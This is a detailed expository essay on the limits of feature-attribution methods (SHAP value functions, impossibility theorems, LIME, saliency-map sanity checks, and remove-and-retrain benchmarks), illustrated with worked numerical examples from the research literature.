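The usual argument for preferring SHAP to other attribution methods is Lundberg and Lee's theorem, which shows that only Shapley values satisfy a short list of desirable properties. The theorem determines the attributions only after an analyst has chosen a value function, the rule for what the model outputs when only some features are known. Two reasonable value functions can give different attributions for the same model and case, and the theorem gives no basis for choosing between them.

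### Two value functions for one model

A model with two features is enough to show this. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so the model ignores x₂. Suppose x₁ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and x₂ always equals x₁. The task is to explain why the output at (1, 1) is 1 when the average output is 0.5.

The marginal value function, also called interventional, fills in unknown features with values from the whole data set. The conditional value function uses only values from cases that match the known features. Suppose only x₂ = 1 is known. The marginal version gives x₁ an equal chance of being 0 or 1, so the expected output is 0.5. Because x₁ and x₂ always match, the conditional version sets x₁ to 1, and the expected output is 1.

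| Known features | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Averaging what each feature adds over the two possible orders gives

Marginal: x₁ gets ½ [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.5, and x₂ gets ½ [(0.5 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0

Conditional: x₁ gets ½ [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25, and x₂ gets the same

Both pairs are Shapley values and each adds up to 0.5, but the conditional pair credits a feature that the model never uses. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, work through this case and explain why it doesn't contradict the rule that a feature without effect gets zero credit. The rule applies to the value function, not the model. Learning x₂ raises the conditional value from 0.5 to 1, so x₂ affects the value function even though it doesn't affect f.

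In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) list several published ways of using the Shapley value to explain models and conclude that, because these disagree, the uniqueness result is "meaningless". They trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional Shapley values also gave credit to the other seven. In a fairness audit, such a result could convince someone that a model uses a protected feature when it does not.

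Conditional values are also hard to estimate. Few patients share exactly the same blood pressure, and if every value in a patient's record is unique, any single feature identifies the patient. Whichever feature comes first then receives the whole difference from the average, so every feature gets the same score when averaged over all orders. According to Sundararajan and Najmi, a tiny amount of noise in the diabetes data is enough to cause this. They tried matching patients whose values were within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of each other, but the attributions changed with the cut-off and they had no clear basis for choosing one.

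Conditional attributions can fall when an increase in the feature raises the model's output. In another of their examples, the model is 100x + y, and the data contain (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often. Raising y from 0 to 1 while x stays at 1 raises the output from 100 to 101, but the attribution to y falls from 16.1 to −7.9. This happens because x is always 1 in these data when y = 0 but can be 0 when y = 1, and x affects the output far more than y does.

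### Which question each version answers

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal version with a causal argument. They distinguish an applicant's real income from the income entered into the model. Real income may depend on age and education, but an analyst can enter a different income and leave the other inputs unchanged. The inputs cause the model's output, and the average effect of such an intervention is exactly the marginal value. Computing it doesn't require knowing how the features affect each other. Janzing and colleagues therefore consider SHAP's conditional definition wrong and its marginal approximation right, and they wrote partly to dissuade others from trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional values more accurately.

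The best argument for conditional Shapley values is that they can credit a feature that a model uses only through a proxy. Suppose a lender's model ignores race but uses neighbourhood, and the two are closely related. Marginal Shapley values give race zero, while conditional ones give it some credit because race helps to predict neighbourhood and therefore the output. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that some fairness researchers want this indirect influence to count, while others find it paradoxical to credit a feature that cannot change the output.

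The two sides are asking different questions. A marginal attribution measures how the output depends on the numbers entered, while a conditional one measures how much each fact about a person helps to predict the output. For this reason, Sarpong and Commey think it is usually ill-posed to ask which attribution is correct, and they note that the two are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent. Ana wants to know which entries on her application the bank's model used, so the marginal version is the right one for her. An auditor looking for proxies has a reason to want the conditional version, but cannot read it as a list of what the model uses.

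The auditor also has to decide which columns count as features. Suppose A and B are independent coin flips and the model outputs 1 only if both are 1. At (1, 1) the output is 0.75 above its average, and A and B are each credited with 0.375. If we add a column C that duplicates B, the model behaves as before, but the conditional attributions change to 0.417 for A and 0.167 each for B and C. B and C together get less than B did alone. Kumar and colleagues derive the general formulas behind this effect and warn that two fairness audits of the same function could produce different numbers. One proposed remedy counts only the feature orderings in which causes come before their effects. Kumar and colleagues object that the result then depends heavily on what the analyst already knows about those causes.

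Sundararajan and Najmi instead restated the uniqueness theorem with conditions on the model itself. Their Baseline Shapley fills in unknown features from a single reference case. It is the only method that meets a list of conditions, including no credit for unused features, symmetry, and attributions that don't depend on units of measurement. Another condition is that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers its attribution. Integrated Gradients becomes the only method if that condition is replaced by the requirement that attributions be proportional to the feature values for any function of the features' sum with a baseline of zero. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, and Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46. Each method is unique under its own conditions, so uniqueness cannot be a reason to prefer either.

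Researchers disagree about the conditions too. Suppose a model adds two independent features, x₁ and x₂. Each is either 1 or 2, but x₁ is 2 half the time and x₂ is 2 nine times in ten. At (2, 2), comparing with the average gives x₁ a score of 0.5 and x₂ a score of 0.1. Sundararajan and Najmi say this violates symmetry, since the model treats the two features alike and they have equal values. Janzing and colleagues consider the scores sensible, because x₁ is further from its average and so contributes more to the unusual output.

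### Inputs that never occur

Marginal values have a cost of their own. In the coin-flip example, computing them means running the model on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur in the data. This did no harm because the model simply returned x₁. Now consider

g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 10x₁(1 − x₂)

In every real case x₁ and x₂ are equal, so the second term is zero and g gives the same output as f. But g(1, 0) is 11, so the marginal attributions at (1, 1) are 3 for x₁ and −2.5 for x₂, instead of 0.5 and 0. The training data would not have determined the model's output at (1, 0), so these scores depend on how the model happened to be fitted. The conditional attributions remain 0.25 and 0.25 because they involve only real cases.

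Kumar and colleagues give a more ordinary example, a data set to which an analyst has added a third column that is the product of the first two. Fixing the first two columns and drawing the third from other records almost always produces an impossible row. They call the choice between the value functions a catch-22, because the conditional version requires a model of how the features are related and the marginal version requires predictions for inputs unlike any in the training data.

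The same objection applies to permutation importance. In *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019), as summarised by Kumar and colleagues, Hooker and Mentch argue that shuffling one column of correlated data forces the model to extrapolate, and that the scores depend heavily on how it extrapolates. The increase in error then partly measures how badly the model handles unrealistic applicants, such as those with tiny incomes and enormous debts. Retraining the model without the feature avoids this, but the score then describes a different model. Shuffling debt only among applicants with similar incomes also avoids unrealistic combinations, but the score is then conditional again, because it measures what debt adds once income is known.

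A dishonest developer can also exploit unrealistic inputs. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate when given data from real people but not when given the artificial rows that Kernel SHAP creates, so the explanations make the models look fair.

When features are independent, the two value functions agree and any combination of ordinary values is possible, but Shapley values can still be uninformative. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. The expected output is zero unless every feature is known, so all features receive equal shares of the output regardless of their values. For two features with values 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5.

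### High scores for irrelevant features

In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) use logic to argue against Shapley values as explanations. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any feature from it would remove the guarantee. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

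In one of their examples, the model has four yes-or-no features and outputs 1 only if x₄ is 1 and exactly two of the other three are 1. At (1, 1, 1, 1) the output is 0. Fixing x₁, x₂ and x₃ at 1 guarantees that output whatever x₄ is, and no other minimal set of features does, so x₄ is irrelevant. Yet x₄ has the largest Shapley value when all 16 possible inputs are equally likely, at 0.17 compared with −0.12 for each of the other three features.

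A relevant feature can also have a Shapley value of zero. A model that outputs x₁ if x₃ is 0 and x₂ if x₃ is 1 returns 1 at (1, 1, 1). Knowing that x₂ and x₃ are both 1 guarantees this output, but knowing only one of them does not, so x₃ is relevant. Its Shapley value is exactly 0, while x₁ gets 0.125 and x₂ gets 0.375.

Huang and Marques-Silva had found such cases by checking every function of up to four yes-or-no features. In *A Refutation* they prove that an irrelevant feature can have the top score whenever there are four or more features, and that a relevant one can score zero for any odd number of features from three up. They assume that all inputs are equally likely, which makes the features independent, so the dispute over marginal and conditional values does not arise. For nine features, they prove that a relevant feature scores zero in at least 65,534 of the 2⁵¹² possible functions.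 They call their bounds loose and leave the true frequencies to later research.

The main objection is that SHAP does not measure relevance in this sense. In the four-feature example, the average output is 3/16, and learning only that x₄ is 1 doubles it to 3/8. The score of 0.17 averages that effect with the effects x₄ has when some or all of the other features are known. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) had already described Shapley values and minimal sufficient sets as two equally valid targets. Shapley values average a feature's importance over other inputs, whereas minimal sufficient sets identify the features that determine this one prediction.

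Huang and Marques-Silva answer that advocates of Shapley values had promised more. They quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko's claim that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. They also argue that a positive score for x₄ could lead a reader to think that changing x₄ could help change the output from 0 to 1, when no minimal set of changes that does so includes x₄. The objection does defend the calculation, because x₄ affects the model's output on other inputs, but it doesn't justify the common practice of reading a SHAP ranking as a list of what decided a case.

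*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), the earlier paper by the same two researchers, proposes a corrected score for readers who want that list. The score is calculated from all the minimal sufficient sets, so irrelevant features get zero and relevant ones do not. Changing the value function also gives irrelevant features zero. If v(S) is 1 when the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 when they don't, the Shapley formula gives ⅓ to each of the first three features in the example and 0 to x₄. The drawback is computing time, because finding every minimal sufficient set is difficult for complex models. The earlier paper also argues that any Shapley-style score that respects relevance is unlikely to have a fast algorithm, even for a class of logical circuits whose ordinary Shapley values are fast to compute.

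### The impossibility theorem

A feature can have a positive Shapley value even when increasing it would lower the output. People often assume otherwise, inferring from a positive score for income that more income would help. Kumar and colleagues give a one-feature counterexample, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. At x = 1 the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so the Shapley value is 2. But the output is at its maximum there, so moving x in either direction lowers it.

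Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. They treat reading an attribution as a statistical test. A user sees the attributions for one prediction and must decide between two hypotheses about how the model behaves nearby, for example that its output rises with income or that it falls. The user may apply any decision rule, including a randomized one. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst-case values over all the models under consideration.

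A user who ignores the attributions and rejects the first hypothesis 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. Any such guessing gives a total of 1. The theorem is that for every attribution method that is complete and linear,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, as usually computed, satisfy both.

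The theorem assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, which is true of a black image or almost any set of training data. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with different linear pieces further away. ReLU networks can do this.

Two models of a single feature show how the proof works. Take a baseline of 0, an input of x = 1, and

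f(x) = x

h(x) = 3x − 2x²

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to this difference, so SHAP and Integrated Gradients both assign 1 to the only feature in each model. But at the input, the slope of f is 1, while the slope of h, 3 − 4x, is −1. Raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises the output of f to 1.1 and lowers that of h to 0.88. Because the attribution is 1 for both models, no rule for interpreting it can distinguish them.

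Models that behave identically near the input can also have different attributions. A third model could match f everywhere above 0.5 but fall to −4 at the baseline. It would be identical to f near the input, but its attribution would be 5. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any behaviour near the input can occur with any attribution, because a model can change as needed between the neighbourhood and the baseline. Adding features doesn't remove the problem. If a model depends on only one feature, completeness and linearity give the others zero attribution, so the problem reduces to the single-feature case.

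A zero score therefore does not prove that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival measure. The scores alone could not support this conclusion, although the theorem does not show that it was false.

Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that any summary of a complicated function will sometimes be the same for two different functions. Their result is stronger because it shows that such pairs exist for exactly the difference the user wants to detect. It is still a worst-case result, and nobody picks trained models to defeat the explanation, so the team also considered models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve. At x = 1, for a range of baselines, the attribution has a different sign from the slope between 25% and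 50% of the time.

### Eight data sets

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether real training avoids the worst case, using five tabular datasets (on wine, credit, chess, bacterial proteins and abalone) and three datasets of small images. They trained ten networks on each dataset and explained 20 test cases per network. To find the correct answers, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output.

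They then tried to use the attributions to answer two questions. The first, whether raising a feature raises the output, matters to someone seeking a better decision. The second, whether the output is unusually sensitive to a feature, matters to someone checking whether a model uses a watermark on an X-ray. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets but failed on others. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

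The result for tables is more damaging, because people ask which way to change a single entry such as income. The image experiment treated each pixel as a separate feature and tested ten pixels at a time. Users of heatmaps more often ask about an object or a region, which the experiment did not test.

Integrated Gradients generally did worse when the baseline set every feature to its average than when it set every feature to its minimum, though its results were often close to guessing with either baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues see no way to know the right baseline in advance without detailed knowledge of the data and the model.

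### Asking the model directly

Their alternative is to run the model on the changes that the user cares about. Suppose the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, and the user wants to detect a change in output of at least ε when the feature moves by up to δ. Trying n random values in that range never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

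If L is 1, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, five runs of the model are enough for a probability of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, require about 20,000 runs for a probability above 90%.

Ana's adviser can find out whether an extra £5,000 of income would help by submitting the application with the higher income and comparing the two results. This takes much less computation than SHAP, which runs the model many times to produce a score that doesn't answer her question.

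The theorem does not rule out every use of attributions. In a linear model, every method recovers the effect of each feature, apart from the choice of scale. The gradient gives the right answer for a small enough change, because it measures the effect of such changes. The theorem may also not hold for some restricted class of models, although limiting how steep a model can be is not enough by itself. Attributions can still be correct as comparisons with the baseline. In the example, x accounts for a rise of 1 between the baseline and the input in both models. Completeness supports that comparison, but it does not justify a prediction about the next change.

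### What theory says about LIME

LIME doesn't have to satisfy completeness, so the impossibility theorem does not cover it. Its main guarantee concerns simple models. According to *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), Garreau and von Luxburg proved in 2020 that LIME recovers a linear function. Intuitively, switching off a feature in a linear model changes the output by the same amount whichever other features are present. A straight-line fit can then match every altered copy exactly, so the weights on the copies make no difference.

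With interactions, the weights do matter. For 2a + 4ab at (1, 1), if each missing feature multiplies a copy's weight by w, the fitted slope for a is

(6 + 2w) / (1 + w)

As w approaches 0, the slope approaches 6, which is the effect of removing a from the complete input. When w is 1, the slope is 4. The values in between are correct answers to slightly different questions, and the user's choice of neighbourhood size determines which value LIME returns.

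Given enough samples, the variant of LIME that matches SmoothGrad returns the model's average gradient over noisy copies of the input. For h(x) = 3x − 2x² at x = 1, this average is −1 at any noise level, so LIME gets the direction right where SHAP and Integrated Gradients give +1. But a wide neighbourhood can hide a real effect. The function sin(x) has a slope of 1 at x = 0, while LIME's fitted slope is exp(−σ²/2) for bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ. This is 0.61 when σ is 1. When σ is 3, the function's rises and falls nearly cancel out and the fitted slope is 0.01, so a user might conclude that the model hardly uses x.

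Local methods also have trouble near decision boundaries. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a proof by Fokkema and colleagues that any attribution method whose scores vary continuously with the input can fail to give correct advice there about how to change the input. This is because the right direction for a change switches abruptly at some points, which continuous scores cannot match.

### When a local explanation is informative

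Günther and colleagues ask how much an explanation adds to what a user already knows. The user starts with a class of functions that the model might be, such as all decision trees, and sees the model's prediction at one point. The prediction rules out functions that give a different prediction at that point. The explanation then rules out functions that would have received a different explanation. It is informative if this makes the remaining set less complex, where complexity means how well the functions in the set can match randomly assigned labels.

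By this definition, an explanation can be faithful to the model and still useless. If a bank explains a score of 38% by repeating that the score is 38%, the explanation is true but rules nothing out. Ruling out a few functions isn't enough either. For example, a gradient of zero at some point in a decision tree rules out only trees with a boundary exactly there, and the remaining trees can behave in almost any way.

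For a linear model, a prediction and a gradient determine the whole function, so the gradient is informative. It stops being informative if the function can have tiny ripples. For example, x + 0.001 sin(10,000x) stays within 0.001 of a straight line of slope 1, but its gradient varies between −9 and 11. Among all differentiable functions, gradients are never informative, because bending any candidate function very close to the input can give it the required gradient without changing its values at the sampled points.

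| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions | functions with low slopes and curvature |
| SHAP (marginal) | decision trees of any depth | shallow decision trees |
| Anchors | decision trees of any depth | shallow decision trees |
| Counterfactual | all differentiable functions | functions with a limit on their slope |

These results are consistent with the finding by Bilodeau and colleagues that gradients are reliable for very small changes. A gradient gives the slope at the input, but it doesn't limit what the model does anywhere else unless the user knows that the model is smooth. An explanation that is "not informative" in this sense can still be useful. A person refused a loan may need only one change that reverses the decision, and a counterfactual supplies it even if it reveals little about the rest of the model.

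Günther and colleagues attribute the problem to explaining arbitrarily complex functions one point at a time, rather than to any particular algorithm. They suggest that developers supply more than a single explanation. A developer could disclose a property of the model, such as a limit on how sharply its output can change, or confirm that an explanation holds throughout a region around the case. For example, Ana's bank could guarantee that raising her income by up to £10,000 would not lower her score, which she can't infer from a contribution of plus 5 points.

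## Tests that scramble the model or remove inputs

Proofs establish what an attribution method can get wrong, but not how it behaves on a particular image network. That requires experiments, and because nobody knows the correct heatmap for a photograph, researchers test heatmaps indirectly. They damage the network and check whether the heatmap changes, or they erase the pixels that the heatmap ranks highest and check whether the network's accuracy falls.

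### Scrambling weights and labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) required at minimum that a heatmap depend on what the network had learned. If the heatmap stays the same when someone replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, it fails this requirement and cannot help anyone debug the network.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" scrambled the weights in two ways. The cascading version started at the output layer and added one layer or block at a time until no trained weights remained, which took 17 steps in the ImageNet network Inception v3. The independent version scrambled one layer at a time and left the others trained. The paper also tested smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

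Four measures compared the maps before and after. Two were rank correlations, which compare how two maps rank the pixels, one using the signs of the scores and the other ignoring them. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares patterns of brightness and contrast patch by patch, and the fourth compares the directions of edges.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed when the model's weights were randomized, but guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were random. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) later confirmed that a bug in the code had kept the guided maps identical even when early layers were random. Guided backpropagation still ignored the last layers in their own runs, so the failure is real but less severe than the original images showed.

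Integrated Gradients and gradient × input fell in between. A bird remained recognisable in their maps after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the signed rank correlation with the original maps dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Both methods multiply by the input, which keeps its outline in the map. Suppose four pixels have values 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.8. Random gradients of 2, −1, −1 and 3 give scores of 0, 0, −0.9 and 2.4. Random gradients of −3, 1, 2 and −2 give scores of 0, 0, 1.8 and −1.6. Both maps highlight the same two pixels, but with opposite signs.

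In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. They trained each network until it got more than 95% of the training images right. Such a network has memorised its answers and does no better than chance on new images. Its gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the correct labels, and its Grad-CAM heatmaps broke up into separate pieces. Guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input maps kept the shape of the digit while the signs of their values changed, and Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate ones.

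They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses neither a model nor training data. The edge detector's output closely resembled the guided backpropagation maps. An edge detector applied to a photograph of a bird outlines the bird, and an observer who expects the network to use the bird may take the outline as confirmation that it does.

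A convolutional network can produce such outlines without any training. In a network with one 3-by-3 filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby units are on. Across a uniform area, the same units are on around every pixel, so the gradient map is flat. At an edge, the pattern of units that are on changes, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter is random.

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

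Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out what guided backpropagation computes in an untrained network. To illustrate the argument, suppose a two-pixel patch is (1, 0) and eight filters of length 1 point in evenly spaced directions. A filter's unit switches on only if the filter points to the same side as the patch, so only the units for (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) switch on.

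Suppose the random signals coming back from the layer above are +1, −1 and +1. The gradient adds the three filters with these signs, giving (1, −1.41), which points well away from the patch's direction. Guided backpropagation drops the negative signal, giving (1.71, −0.71), which is much closer. With hundreds of filters, the parts perpendicular to the patch cancel out, and the sum points almost exactly along the patch. When this happens in every patch, the map is a copy of the image.

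Nie and colleagues proved that in a random three-layer convolutional network with enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image whichever class is being explained, whereas the plain gradient returns noise. This depends on the filters being small. A 3-by-3 colour patch has only 27 values, so roughly a thousand filters are enough to bring the error below 0.1. A fully connected network, in which each hidden unit takes the whole image as input, reproduced a picture less well with 70,000 hidden units than a convolutional network did with 64 filters. Deconvolution also returns noise in the basic random network, but it reproduces the image once the network has a max-pooling layer, because the record of which values were largest mostly identifies units that were active.

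Training makes the copy incomplete. The first trained layers respond mainly to edges, so patches without edges drop out, and later layers filter out more of the background. This leaves a clean outline of the object, which people find convincing, but the filtering hardly depends on the class. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, Nie and colleagues compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes. The gradient maps differed far more than the guided backpropagation maps. They also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that the network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. This changed the gradient map a great deal but the guided backpropagation map almost not at all.

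### The rank-one argument

Layer-wise relevance propagation can also fail because one common setting of its αβ-rule passes on only positive contributions. Each step backwards then multiplies the relevance scores by a matrix of nonnegative shares. Suppose every layer has two units. The first sends 70% of its relevance to the first unit in the layer below and 30% to the second, while the second sends 40% to the first and 60% to the second. The table traces relevance from two starting points, which could stand for the classes "cat" and "dog".

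| Layers passed | All relevance starts on unit 1 | All relevance starts on unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 |

Each layer shrinks the gap between the two columns to 30% of its previous size. After ten layers the gap is below 0.00001, and the heatmaps for "cat" and "dog" look the same. Sixt and colleagues proved that a long product of non-negative matrices converges to a matrix of rank one if the matrices approach a limit with no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. A rank-one matrix turns every input into the same pattern, changing only its size or sign. Rescaling the map for display then removes the differences in size.

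Negative shares can prevent this. If the first unit sends shares of 2 and −1 and the second sends −1 and 2, the total relevance stays the same, but the gap between the two units' relevance triples at each layer. The basic relevance rule and DeepLIFT let negative values influence the result, and neither converged in the experiments. When Sixt and colleagues changed DeepLIFT so that positive and negative relevance no longer mixed, it converged.

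They tested the argument on 200 images per network. For each image, they started with two random sets of relevance scores near the output and measured how similar the sets had become near the input. Even in a six-layer network, the positive-only rule brought the median cosine similarity above 0.999999, where 1 means the same direction. The αβ-rule also converged with α = 2 and β = 1, its most common setting, as did RectGrad, deconvolution, guided backpropagation and several relatives of relevance propagation. In trained networks, these methods produced nearly identical maps for the correct class and a random class.

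Practitioners often combine the rules, as in the work on tissue images. Sixt and colleagues tried a mixture with the basic rule in the final layers and the αβ-rule in the convolutional ones. Scrambling VGG-16 then changed how strongly each area of the maps was shaded, but not the detail within each area. They suggest that the problem went unnoticed for so long because the standard test images contain one object each, so nobody asked for a map of a second class. They also accept that such maps may suffice for a disease like Alzheimer's, where local features predict the diagnosis and the scan contains no competing evidence.

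### Scores or information

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) interpret these maps more favourably in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They argue that the maps show which information from the image the network used, and that people misread them as scores for pixels. In their account, every method in the group filters out backward signals that point away from the input, so each layer brings the map closer to the image. Random weights do not disturb this filtering, which is why scrambling them does not change the maps.

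Experiments by Zheng and colleagues challenge each of the earlier explanations. Nie and colleagues had assumed weights drawn from a bell curve, but weights spread evenly over all directions worked equally well. The rank-one argument does not directly cover guided backpropagation, which is not a product of non-negative matrices. The argument also implies that the maps should survive any change to the later layers, yet they lost much of their content when Zheng and colleagues set most of the weights in those layers to zero instead of randomizing them. This result is weaker evidence against the argument than it seems, because the theorem excludes matrices with columns of zeros.

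Zheng and colleagues tested whether guided backpropagation maps contain information the network can use by feeding them back into an image classifier in place of the photographs. The maps still supported some of the classifier's decisions but not others, and more of its errors were in the second group. The maps therefore contain some information about the network. But a user who asks why it answered "cat" instead of "dog" needs a map that differs between those answers, and treating the map as information instead of a score does not make it differ.

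### Replies to the randomization test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute the similar maps to the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a sensible map highlights it whether the network is trained or random. Similarity between the two networks' maps therefore can't be used to judge the method.

They designed tasks in which the maps for a trained network and a random one should differ. In one task, each picture joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. The espresso came from a group of five classes that determined the label, and the baboon came from a group that did not affect it. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both halves for the random one. It also passed a test with digits, in which the network had to detect whether the bottom half of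 the picture was missing.

These results fit Nie and colleagues' account, in which trained layers filter out what the network's task doesn't require. If the task never requires the baboon, the network can learn to discard it. By contrast, the network has to recognise both animals in Selvaraju and colleagues' photograph of a cat and a dog, and guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map for each. Yona and Greenfeld showed that guided backpropagation's maps depend on training, but not that the method can separate two classes the network has learned. They conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

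A different objection concerns the measurement. SSIM multiplies two terms for each patch, and one of them is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two unrelated patches of noise have a covariance of zero, which makes the term almost zero, so the test counts the map as completely changed. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that gradients in deep ReLU networks look much like noise, which helps them to a good result.

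Scrambling from the top also leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after scrambling. Units with large activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose one group of units has activations at least ten times those of an equally large group, and the stronger group's total contribution to a unit above is positive. By Binder and colleagues' formula, the weaker group contributes more under random weights at most about 3% of the time. Some networks have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. In one such network, a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the originals after a layer was randomized, so a faithful map should stay partly the same.

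Binder and colleagues, several of whom helped invent relevance propagation, recommend using the test only to detect whether scrambling has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass. Their point about intact lower layers is sound, but it does not justify the positive-only rules, which also gave the same map for different classes in a trained, unscrambled network.

Test results also depend on the network's design. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) tested guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients on three networks that locate objects in photographs. Both methods did equally well on the newest network, EfficientDet-D0, which contains no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation has nothing to modify and becomes the ordinary gradient. On the older Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation did worse than Integrated Gradients.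 Padmanabhan and colleagues judged the maps partly by eye on 15 detections, so their ranking of the networks is rough.

### What a pass or a fail proves

Passing a test that scrambles the model's weights proves very little, because a program that used the weights only to seed a random-number generator would also pass. It would produce a new pattern of noise after every change to the weights without explaining anything.

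A failed test is more informative once the tester has ruled out other causes. Binder and colleagues report, from a reply by two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, that the method fails if the tester discards the signs of its scores and passes if the tester keeps them. That failure comes mainly from the display, and a user can avoid it by showing positive and negative scores in different colours. The display does not explain guided backpropagation's failure on standard networks. A derivation predicts the method's behaviour, and its maps barely change when the user asks about another class. It can still show which parts of a photograph get through the network's filters, but it should not be used as evidence for why the network chose one class over another.

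### Deleting the highest-ranked pixels

Removal tests keep the trained network and alter the image. The tester replaces the pixels that a map ranks highest with grey or another neutral value, runs the network again and records how far its score for the class falls. A steeper fall is supposed to mean a better map. Binder and colleagues tested 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a variant that pastes in blurred patches. Guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, which was almost the reverse of their order in the randomization test.

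But a photograph full of grey holes is unlike anything in the training data, and a network may fail on it for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by greying out 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs at random. A network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network trained from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs therefore still held the information needed for most of the answers, and about 63 of the 76 points lost came from their unfamiliar look. Blurring patches instead of greying them makes the images look less unnatural but doesn't eliminate the problem.

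Hooker and colleagues used a small artificial data set to show that removing features without retraining the model can mislead. Only four of its 16 features carried information about the answer. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, the model's accuracy fell quickly as they removed features in that order, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until they had removed all 12 useless features.

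### Removing and retraining

Their method, remove-and-retrain, applies this remedy to photographs. The tester computes a map for every image in the training and test sets, greys out the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels, and trains a new network on the altered images. The best mapping method is the one whose top-ranked pixels, when removed, most reduce the new network's accuracy. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods and variants on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs. They made 540 altered data sets, including some that kept the top-ranked pixels and erased the rest, and trained five networks on each.

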